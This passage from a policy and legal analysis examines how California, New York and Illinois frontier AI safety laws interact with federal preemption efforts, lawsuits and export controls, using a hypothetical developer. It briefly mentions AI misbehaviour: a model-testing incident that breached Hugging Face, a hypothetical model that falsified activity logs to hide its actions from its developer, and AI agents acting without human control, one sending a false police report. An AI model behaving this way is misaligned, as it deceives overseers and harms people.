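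Alabama, which has no comparable frontier law, is investigating OpenAI under its consumer protection law. It had earlier joined other states in demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face breach, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That demand went further than anything SB 53 authorizes, though it was not a court order.

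### Too heavy or too light?

Supporters point out that the three laws apply to few companies and require little that is new. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 legally requires practices that the major companies already claim to follow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that a common state model is emerging, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the states coordinated on purpose. Even the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

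Critics of state regulation worry about the combined effect of state laws. OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom in August that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a few Democratic states are imposing costly rules on the whole country.

Their argument is stronger against the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures than against these three laws. A developer can write one framework and one transparency report that satisfy all three states. But it must send incident reports to several agencies, register twice and pay for an audit, and New York could add more reporting rules. These costs are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue, so it may not deter one that is in a hurry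 to launch.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents may not count as a covered employee. California's general labor law still protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, so "illusion" overstates the problem. But the engineer has weaker protection when reporting something dangerous that breaks no law.

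The larger complaint is that California cannot check what companies tell it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. So far, the law has relied more on trust than on verification. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An Illinois auditor could ask about those safeguards where they formed part of the company's framework. Singer and colleagues defend the law as a first step, but they also want California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

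Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong, but he later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behavior demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the breach, because the kill switch it required helps only if the developer notices that something is wrong.

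In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 by having developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). That would address the gap the breach exposed. In September, OpenAI also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

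Around December 1, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of advanced AI with "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

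## The federal effort to set aside state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws that his administration considers excessive. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By early December 2026, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado and backed another against Minnesota, but no one appeared to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court.

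### What the order set in motion

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. It says differing state rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. It also claims that states make companies build ideological bias into their models and regulate business outside their borders.

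A draft of the order that leaked before the signing criticized California's SB 53, but the signed order names only Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says may force models to give false results.

The signed order also added exemptions that were not in the draft, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). The order directs White House advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, but the proposal must spare state rules on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. The law firm attributes the exemptions to pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida.

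| Task | Who was responsible | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against state AI laws | A new Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Task force created in January; the department joined one suit and supported another |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no list has come to light |
| Conditions on broadband funding | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no notice has come to light |
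| Statement on deceptive AI | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Proposal published in July; no final version has come to light |
| Inquiry into a federal reporting standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign that it has begun |
| Proposal for a federal law | White House advisers | No deadline | Four-page recommendation in March |

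### The missing Commerce list

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and refer some of them to the Justice Department. According to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), it had not done so by April 24, six weeks after the deadline. No list naming a frontier AI law has come to light since.

The order requires the list to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs". The three frontier laws do not fit that description because they do not dictate what a model should answer. The list must also include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and this category could include SB 53. A developer could argue that California forces it to discuss catastrophic risks it does not believe in, but the argument would be hard to win because SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its own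 practices.

The delay also holds up the funding conditions. States on the list would lose "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which is for purposes other than building internet networks. Gibson Dunn put the total at around $20 billion for all states and doubted that losing a share would change many states' laws, especially California's. The order also directs other agencies to consider whether they can reserve grants for states that agree not to enforce such laws. But agencies must follow the criteria Congress set for each grant, and those rarely concern AI. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the federal government may not use the loss of funding to coerce a state.

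The FCC's task is the closest to what the frontier laws cover. The order directs the agency to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A single federal report could then replace the separate ones that California, New York and Illinois require. But the FCC mainly regulates telecommunications, such as cellphone service, and has never claimed authority over AI providers. It cannot override a state's rules for a business that it has no authority to regulate. Gibson Dunn found nothing in the Communications Act that would support such a standard.

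### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposal in July 2026, nearly four months late, after a 2–0 vote. The FTC argues that AI companies lead people to believe their systems try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal deceives its customers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so the FTC reasons that federal law overrides a state law requiring such steering "to the extent it conflicts".

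Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception. A company could also avoid liability by telling users plainly what its model is meant to do, although a notice buried in the terms of service might not be enough. The firm thinks state laws requiring transparency or risk management could arguably coexist with this policy.

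Under SB 53, a developer might promise in its safety framework to block requests for help with making a pathogen. If its model then refuses such a request, it would be difficult to call the refusal a hidden distortion, because the user can see it and SB 53 requires the company to publish its approach to safeguards.

The proposal has legal problems even where it fits better. According to Gibson Dunn, a policy statement guides the FTC's enforcement but lacks the force of a regulation, so it cannot override a state law. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that states have long enforced their consumer protection laws alongside Section 5, often in cooperation with the FTC. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would let a federal agency decide which AI answers are accurate enough.

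A company could still face legal trouble with both state and federal governments. If it adjusts a hiring model to comply with a state discrimination law, the FTC might investigate the company for deception, and under the proposal, intending to obey state law would be no defense.

### The lawsuits over Colorado and Minnesota

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, over the state's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. The law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring. It exempted measures meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. xAI claimed that the law violated its free-speech rights, burdened interstate commerce, and denied due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v.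 Weiser*.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court to limit state power over AI. The department relied only on equal protection. It argued that Colorado both compelled developers to discriminate and allowed them to discriminate in the name of diversity, according to the summary in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

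That choice had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an automatic right to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. The judge let the department join the case the same day, and Colorado did not object.

Three days later, the court put the case on hold at the federal government's request, with xAI and Colorado in agreement. Colorado may not enforce the law or open an investigation under it for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. That request is due within 28 days after the state finishes its rules for the law or its replacement. By mid-November, the docket showed no such request, and no judge had decided whether the law was constitutional.

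Colorado's legislature then replaced the law. The privacy group EPIC writes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new version, SB 26-189, drops many of the disputed provisions and may leave xAI with little to sue over. National Law Review attributes the effort partly to federal pressure, which is plausible, but Colorado also had its own doubts. Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes since he signed the 2024 law, and before President Trump issued his order, the state had already postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. The change did not satisfy the FTC, which used the revised law as its main example in July.

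In August the Justice Department again supported xAI, this time against Minnesota's ban on using AI to create fake nude images of real people ("nudification"). According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view without making the government a party to the case.

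Neither case is much of a model for challenging the frontier laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not regulate how companies treat people of different races or sexes, so the equal protection argument does not apply. The department would need a different theory, such as compelled speech or a burden on interstate commerce, and could not use the 1964 act to join a company's suit automatically. Companies have also filed no suit for it to join. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks, so they have less reason to sue than xAI had in Colorado.

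### Why the order cannot override a state law

A state law can be preempted only if it conflicts with a federal law. Ropes & Gray explains that the December order cannot displace state law on its own because it is neither an act of Congress nor a regulation that Congress authorized. The president therefore cannot order California to stop enforcing SB 53, although he can tell the Justice Department to sue the state.

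If California sought a penalty from a developer, the developer could not defend itself by citing the order. It would have to point to a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution. It could raise that argument in its defense, or sue the state attorney general first if it faced a credible threat of enforcement. The federal government could support the developer in either case or bring its own suit against the state. Until a court rules for the challenger, the developer has to obey the state law.

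The order's own wording would also make a direct federal suit harder to win. It directs officials to act "until such a national standard exists", which implies that none exists yet. Ropes & Gray expects judges to ask what federal interest a state law injures when there is no federal rule. Congress has so far declined to enact one that would override state laws.

The commerce argument is also weak. Gibson Dunn finds no evidence that the main state AI laws favor local companies over those from other states. It also doubts that a claim of excessive burden on interstate commerce would succeed after the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rules in 2023. The firm advises businesses to keep complying, and its view deserves some weight because many of its readers would prefer to hear that they could stop.

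The order may have had more influence through politics than through law. Axios reports that White House officials have called legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the officials disliked. In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted AI laws, compared with 38 in all of 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without much reducing the number of laws passed. Because the 2026 count covers only half a year, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the order. Illinois still enacted SB 315 seven months after the president signed the order.

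### Is federal policy consistent?

The December order says that American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Six months later, the same administration issued the June 12 order and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Losing a flagship product is a far heavier burden than publishing a safety framework, and none of the three state laws lets an official pull a model from the market.

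The contrast continued after June. In late September, Attorney General Todd Blanche said of new AI laws, "We don't need it," and argued that existing law was enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November, his department set up a second task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its job is separate from that of the task force created to challenge state laws.

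The administration responds that national security is a federal matter. The Constitution gives the federal government responsibility for defense and power over foreign trade. The NSA can learn whether a foreign military is trying to obtain a model, while California or New York officials usually cannot. On this view, an export order addresses a danger that only the federal government can assess, and a state rule adds costs that help China catch up. The Justice Department (2026) made a version of the second point in the Colorado case, where Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security".

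This is a good reason for states not to make export decisions, but a weak objection to SB 53, which does not let California decide who may use a model. The order's concern for start-ups also has little relevance to the frontier laws, since their heaviest duties fall only on large developers.

The states answer that their laws protect public safety, which has always been part of their work. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers in Chicago, Illinois must deal with the consequences whether the attacker is a foreign spy or a local criminal. Many state officials also want federal rules. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

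National security and public safety overlap more than either side suggests. SB 53 covers large cyberattacks, and fear of such attacks also prompted the federal action in June. A developer that writes one framework to satisfy California will probably use it everywhere, so California in effect sets a rule for the other 49 states. The administration can fairly argue that a danger to the whole country should be regulated nationally.

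The federal government has not offered rules that could replace the state laws. Its review framework gives the public no safety report, and because the text is secret, nobody outside government can tell whether it requires developers to report accidents after release. If a court struck down the three state laws now, no known federal rule would require developers to publish safety reports or report accidents.

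## When federal release controls and state laws apply to the same model

In 2027 a single model could come under a federal review, an export order and three state safety laws. Its developer could usually obey all of them, and most of the difficulty comes from federal secrecy. No court has ruled on these conflicts, so these conclusions are inferences from the legal texts and older cases.

### An invented launch, step by step

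Larkspur, a hypothetical developer in San Francisco, has $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in all three states. It has trained a closed model using more than 10^26 computational operations, has agreed to take part in the federal review, and plans to release the model publicly on March 16, 2027.

- **January 4:** The NSA director designates the model a covered frontier model.
- **January 18:** Larkspur gives the government access for 30 days.
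- **February 3:** Government testers find a serious way around the safeguards.
- **February 17:** The 30 days end. Larkspur adds a filter and gives the model to its trusted partners, a group of banks and utilities.
- **March 5:** The Commerce Department sends an is-informed letter that requires a license before any foreign person gets access.

The NSA's designation adds no state duties. The state laws apply to Larkspur because of its revenue and the computing power it used, regardless of the model's hacking ability. By January 4, the company must publish a safety framework for California and New York and file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but it does not delay its requirement for transparency reports. None of these documents has to mention a designation, so Larkspur can keep it confidential.

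Federal testing does not trigger a transparency report, because giving someone a model mainly for evaluation is not deployment. That exemption would probably not cover an agency that began using the model for its own work. If the NSA used the model against foreign networks during the 30 days, Larkspur would arguably have deployed it and would have to publish a report. Larkspur would not have to assess the dangers of the NSA's operation, since all three laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk.

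The bypass on February 3 is probably not a reportable incident in any of the three states, because it has hurt nobody and human testers defeated the safeguards, so the model did not deceive its developer. But if Larkspur promised in its safety framework not to deploy a model with a known serious bypass, it has to fix the fault, or change the framework and publish the change with its reasons within 30 days. Larkspur also cannot tell the public that the safeguards held, because the state laws prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

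Larkspur must publish its transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results, by February 17, almost a month before the public release. Giving banks access to the model counts as deployment because they are using it to find flaws in their own software, not evaluating the model. Federal officials may have wanted nobody to know yet that the model existed. Larkspur can redact some details, but none of the laws lets it postpone the report because its first customers are secret.

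When the Commerce Department's letter arrives on March 5, Larkspur cannot check nationalities quickly, just as Anthropic could not in June 2026, so it cuts off its partners and postpones the launch. None of the three state frontier laws requires a developer to keep a model available, and a suspension does not count as an incident under them. Larkspur can therefore obey both the letter and the laws, though it should correct the release date in its transparency report.

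The letter could still cause Larkspur to break a promise. Suppose its framework says that a British laboratory will test every major change to the safeguards. The laboratory's staff are foreign persons, so Larkspur now needs a license before it can let them use the model. If Larkspur skips the test, it violates its framework and could face a state penalty. It can avoid this by hiring American testers and publishing an amended framework.

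California's older Unruh Civil Rights Act comes closer to a direct conflict because it forbids businesses to refuse customers over their citizenship or immigration status. If Larkspur managed to verify nationalities and blocked only foreigners, it would be doing what the act normally prohibits. The act allows discrimination based on verified immigration status where federal law requires it. This exception does not mention citizenship, but a valid export order would override the state rule anyway.

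### A request to keep an incident quiet

Now suppose that on March 8 Larkspur's engineers learn that the model, while working for one of the banks, falsified its activity logs to hide its actions from Larkspur. They conclude that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident. Larkspur must report it to New York and Illinois by March 11 and to California by March 23. An NSA official asks Larkspur not to tell anyone about the incident.

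Larkspur still has to report, because a phone call does not change state law. It can probably satisfy both the federal and state governments by keeping the reports brief. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement", so Larkspur does not have to explain how the model altered the logs. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets state officials share reports with the federal government, and requires them to strongly consider national security before sending a report to anyone.

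The case would be harder if officials said the facts were classified. Federal rules allow the government to classify only information that it owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. It could therefore classify the NSA's analysis of Larkspur's logs, but not normally the logs themselves. If Larkspur could not describe the incident without revealing classified analysis, federal criminal law would probably displace the state duty to that extent. Larkspur could then report that an incident had occurred and that federal law prevented it from saying more.

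### When a state will accept a federal standard

The state laws let a developer follow a federal standard in place of some state rules, but only after state officials designate it. In California, officials may by regulation designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. A designated document must set incident reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state.

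The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly the same clause. The Illinois General Assembly's version is broader but harder to satisfy.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must officials designate a federal document that qualifies? | No | No | Yes |
| What the document must cover | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits |
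| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, but the state gets a copy of each federal report | The whole act |

A developer that wants to use the federal standard must declare this to the state. From then on, breaking the federal standard also breaks the state law. A guideline that was voluntary under federal law would therefore become mandatory for that developer, and a state attorney general could enforce it.

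### Could the secret framework qualify?

The review framework's voluntary status would not disqualify it, because all three laws accept a federal guidance document that "states" standards, even if the document binds no one.

The framework's secrecy is a more serious problem, although no clause expressly requires a federal standard to be public. State officials cannot judge whether a document is equivalent without reading it, and a developer that had attended the White House briefings might not be free to give them a copy. California would also have to designate the framework by regulation, which normally involves inviting public comment, and people could not comment usefully on a text they had not seen.

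The framework also seems to omit incident reporting, which a substitute for the state rules has to cover. Every step known to outsiders comes before a model's public release. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, but one company's promise is not a law, regulation or guidance document. If the secret text contains a reporting rule, California and New York might be able to accept it. Illinois would also require independent audits, which no account of the framework mentions.

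Based on the public evidence, the framework almost certainly does not qualify. Even if it did, developers would still need a safety framework and transparency reports in California and New York. The administration could help developers more by publishing a short federal standard that requires incident reports within 72 hours. California and New York could accept that standard without action by Congress.

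By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must also assess whether the state's definition of a frontier model is out of date, taking into account thresholds in federal law or guidance. The department cannot align California's threshold with the NSA's, because the NSA's is classified.

### Redactions and federal contracts

The three states use the same wording on redaction. A developer may remove material from its published documents where this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or "the national security of the United States". It may also redact "to comply with any federal or state law".

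In its February transparency report, Larkspur could leave out how the bypass works, since a criminal could copy the method. It could probably also withhold the partners' names, which the laws do not require. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full text for five years.

The developer initially decides what to redact, and no state official has to approve that decision. If a state attorney general later sued, a court would decide whether the redaction was necessary. A letter from the NSA explaining the danger would be good evidence for Larkspur, but a request for silence with no explanation would be weaker. The company could not cite national security to hide a test result that was merely embarrassing.

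These clauses apply only to documents that a developer publishes, so Larkspur has no express right to black out parts of its confidential incident reports or its regular summaries of risks from internal use. This probably matters little while the states require so little detail, but it could matter more if New York used its rulemaking authority to require further information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that authority as broad.

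California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, and neither did the engrossed version of the Illinois bill (Illinois General Assembly). If joining the federal framework means signing a contract, the contract's confidentiality terms could exempt Larkspur from some duties in California but not from the same duties in New York.

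The contract clause could also weaken protection for whistleblowers. California and Illinois prohibit contracts that stop a developer's risk staff from reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general. A federal agreement that banned such reports might be effective in California because of the clause, but Larkspur would break Illinois law by signing it. A court could limit the clause's effect by reading "strictly conflicts" to mean that it is impossible for the company to obey both the contract and the state law. It might also refuse to apply the clause to a term that the developer had asked for.

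### Can the executive order or the framework override state law?

Like the December 2025 order, Executive Order 14409 cannot displace state law on its own. The main precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told about their right to consular help. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum bound the state. The president's strong interest in keeping an international commitment did not let him make domestic law alone.

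Executive Order 14409 is a weaker basis for preemption than Bush's memorandum because it gives the states no instructions. Its Federal Register text even directs officials to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It would be odd to read this as intended to stop states from learning about the same models.

The federal government's best precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), because it also concerned a California disclosure law. The state required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could claim unpaid benefits. Presidents had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries that relied on a voluntary claims process. The Supreme Court wrote that California was using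 "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", and struck down the state law by five votes to four.

The administration could make much the same argument about frontier models, since it relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and the states threaten penalties. But in *Garamendi* the president's policy consisted of agreements with foreign governments, and the Court relied on a long history of presidents settling such claims with Congress's acquiescence. In *Medellín* the Court stressed that this practice was narrow. Executive Order 14409 is a domestic arrangement with American companies, and no comparable history supports it. California also has a stronger interest in preventing cyberattacks on its hospitals than it had in insurance policies sold in prewar Europe.

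The comparison would be closer if the United States signed an agreement with allies on testing frontier models and promised to keep the results secret. A state demand for those results could then interfere with a commitment to another country. But a court might still decide that *Garamendi* applies only to the settlement of old claims.

The review framework has even less legal force than the executive order. A judge cannot find that a state law conflicts with the framework without seeing it, although the government could offer to show it to the judge in private. If the framework is truly voluntary, a developer that finds the terms incompatible with state law can also decline to join.

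### Requests and export orders

An informal federal request almost certainly cannot displace state law. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), a drug company argued that federal regulators would have rejected the warning that state law required. The Supreme Court said that only agency action with the force of law could displace the state requirement. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies even though the executive branch had objected to it. So when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, that request gave it no defense against SB 53.

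An is-informed letter is different because it is issued under the EAR and ECRA. If the letter is lawful, it would override a state law that required a developer to do what the letter prohibits. *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) suggests that this would be true even if the developer had not applied for a license. In that case, makers of generic drugs could not strengthen their warning labels without federal regulators' help. The Court excused them from a state duty to strengthen the labels even though they could have asked for that help.

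That principle would protect Larkspur if a state ordered it to give a foreign auditor access to the model. It does not excuse the company from filing a disclosure statement, reporting an incident, or publishing a transparency report, which needs no license under a letter that controls only the model.

The government could argue instead that the state laws are an obstacle to federal export policy. The leading case is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions, which the president could adjust as Burma's government changed its behavior. The Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law displaced the state rule. Massachusetts was penalizing some business that Congress had chosen to allow, and its fixed penalty left the president with less to offer Burma in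 negotiations.

ECRA similarly gives the president flexible control over exports. If California banned the supply of frontier models to a country that BIS had approved, the ban would probably be preempted under *Crosby*. But SB 53 does not penalize anyone for dealing with a foreign country. After a company reports a dangerous model, the Commerce Department can still restrict exports, permit them or change its decision. A state might obstruct federal policy if it forced a company to publish an attack method that the department was trying to keep from foreign intelligence, but the redaction clauses should prevent that.

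### What ECRA's preemption clause covers

The part of ECRA that authorizes export controls has no general preemption clause. A separate part, the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018, does preempt some state laws. It limits American companies' participation in boycotts that foreign countries organize against US allies. Under 50 U.S.C. 4842(c), the Act and its regulations override state laws about participating in those boycotts or providing information about them.

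The clause is based on a 1977 law that Congress passed after several states had made their own rules about the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The clause shows that Congress knew how to displace state law on a trade issue, including state rules about information. A court could reasonably infer that Congress did not mean to displace state law throughout export control law.

That inference helps the states, but the Supreme Court held in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995) that an express clause does not rule out implied preemption. In *Crosby*, the Court struck down a state law even though the federal sanctions law had no preemption clause. These cases suggest that an export order can override a state rule that actually conflicts with it, while the rest of that state's law stays in force.

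### The commerce clause after the pork case

A developer could also argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce, since its safety framework will affect how it works everywhere.

The pork producers made a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. They said California's rule had the practical effect of controlling farms in other states and was therefore almost automatically invalid. The Supreme Court rejected that theory because many state laws affect business elsewhere and the doctrine mainly bars states from favoring their own companies. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 treat in-state and out-of-state developers the same.

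The producers also argued that the burden on interstate trade outweighed any benefit to Californians. They lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about why, and six still accepted that courts can weigh burdens against benefits. A developer can therefore still try this argument, but it would have to show a substantial burden, which is difficult when one set of documents can largely satisfy all three states.

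Ropes & Gray suggests that states can defend other AI laws by arguing that a company could change its model only for users in that state. This defense is less useful for a law that requires companies to publish a safety framework, because everyone can read a framework published online. But readers in other states receive only information, and the law does not require their governments or businesses to do anything.

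The conflict would be more serious if states imposed contradictory requirements. If Illinois required a safeguard that New York prohibited, a developer might have to build two models or leave one state. Different reporting deadlines do not create that problem, because a company can meet them all by meeting the shortest one.

Courts look more closely at state laws that affect foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the tax kept the country from speaking "with one voice" in foreign trade. A state limit on selling models abroad would face this test, but the three current laws set no such limit. The *Barclays* decision makes it hard for the executive branch to create a conflict just by objecting to a state law.

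### Does federal clearance protect a developer from a state?

Suppose the Commerce Department withdraws its letter on April 2 and Larkspur releases the model to the public the next day. In May, California's attorney general finds that the company launched without a safeguard it had promised in its framework. Larkspur replies that the NSA tested the model and Commerce allowed the release.

That reply would probably fail. Under SB 53, the test is whether Larkspur kept its own promise, and neither federal body decided that. The Commerce Department lifted an export restriction when it withdrew the letter, but it did not certify that the model complied with state law. The White House has also insisted that developers neither need nor receive federal permission to launch, so a developer can hardly claim to have relied on it. If Larkspur wrote in its transparency report that the government had approved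 the model, the attorney general might even call that misleading.

Formal approval does not always protect a company either. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) was a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label, but the Supreme Court upheld her state-law damages for inadequate warning, partly because the company could have strengthened the label itself.

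In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, the Court barred state claims that would have imposed different safety requirements on a heart catheter that regulators had examined in detail before approving. But that decision depended on an express preemption clause for medical devices. Despite the same clause, the Court had allowed state claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) over a pacemaker that went through a much lighter federal clearance. The frontier model review has no preemption clause, and outsiders can't tell how thorough it is.

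Federal clearance could still help Larkspur as evidence. A judge setting a penalty might be more lenient with a company that had let the NSA test its model and fixed the problems the testers found. Larkspur would need permission to disclose that evidence, and the government has so far refused to release even the names of trusted partners.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

A lawsuit in California may test whether federal involvement protects developers from an order by a state court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. They also want to stop AI systems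 from independently conducting or directing research into such systems.

This is far more than any of the three state frontier laws allows. The plaintiffs rely instead on the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). That law lets private parties ask a judge to stop an "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, whereas only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

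The complaint cites the companies' own statements against them, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It also lists cases of AI agents acting without human control, including one that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Safety reports that developers publish under state law could provide evidence for similar suits.

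Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the practices that the nonprofits' complaint calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

The plaintiffs face several difficulties under California law, apart from any federal issues. To bring a claim over an unlawful practice, they must identify another law that the practice breaks, and no California statute bans building superintelligence. They could point to hacking laws for the incidents they list, but those laws would more naturally justify an order against hacking than a freeze on research. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that a medical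 association could rely on staff time it had diverted to counter an insurer's policy.

The companies may reply that the Legislature considered the dangers and chose transparency over a ban. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the Legislature has clearly permitted. SB 53 does not fit that description well, because it regulates frontier development without expressly authorizing it, and the Legislature wrote that the act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A judge might still decline to order a freeze because elected officials are better placed to make that decision.

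Federal clearance is unlikely to provide this kind of protection. The voluntary review does not authorize anything that would otherwise be illegal, and Executive Order 14409 creates no right that the companies could enforce against the nonprofits. A BIS license would permit only particular exports and would not cover training a more capable model. The companies could not move the case to federal court just by raising preemption as a defense, so a state judge would probably hear that argument first.

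The companies' preemption argument would nevertheless be stronger against a freeze than against SB 53. The military and the NSA use frontier models, so a California judge who halted work at five leading developers would affect the country's defense and its competition with China. The federal government could raise these effects in court, and a judge would probably take them seriously when deciding whether an order was in the public interest. But *Medellín* suggests that, to show preemption, the companies would still need to find a federal law that the freeze would violate.

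In the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business, Congress protected companies from damages and penalties for obeying orders issued under the act. Executive Order 14409 contains no such protection, and a president could not create it just by adding it to the order.

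## Bills that would let Washington block models and override state laws

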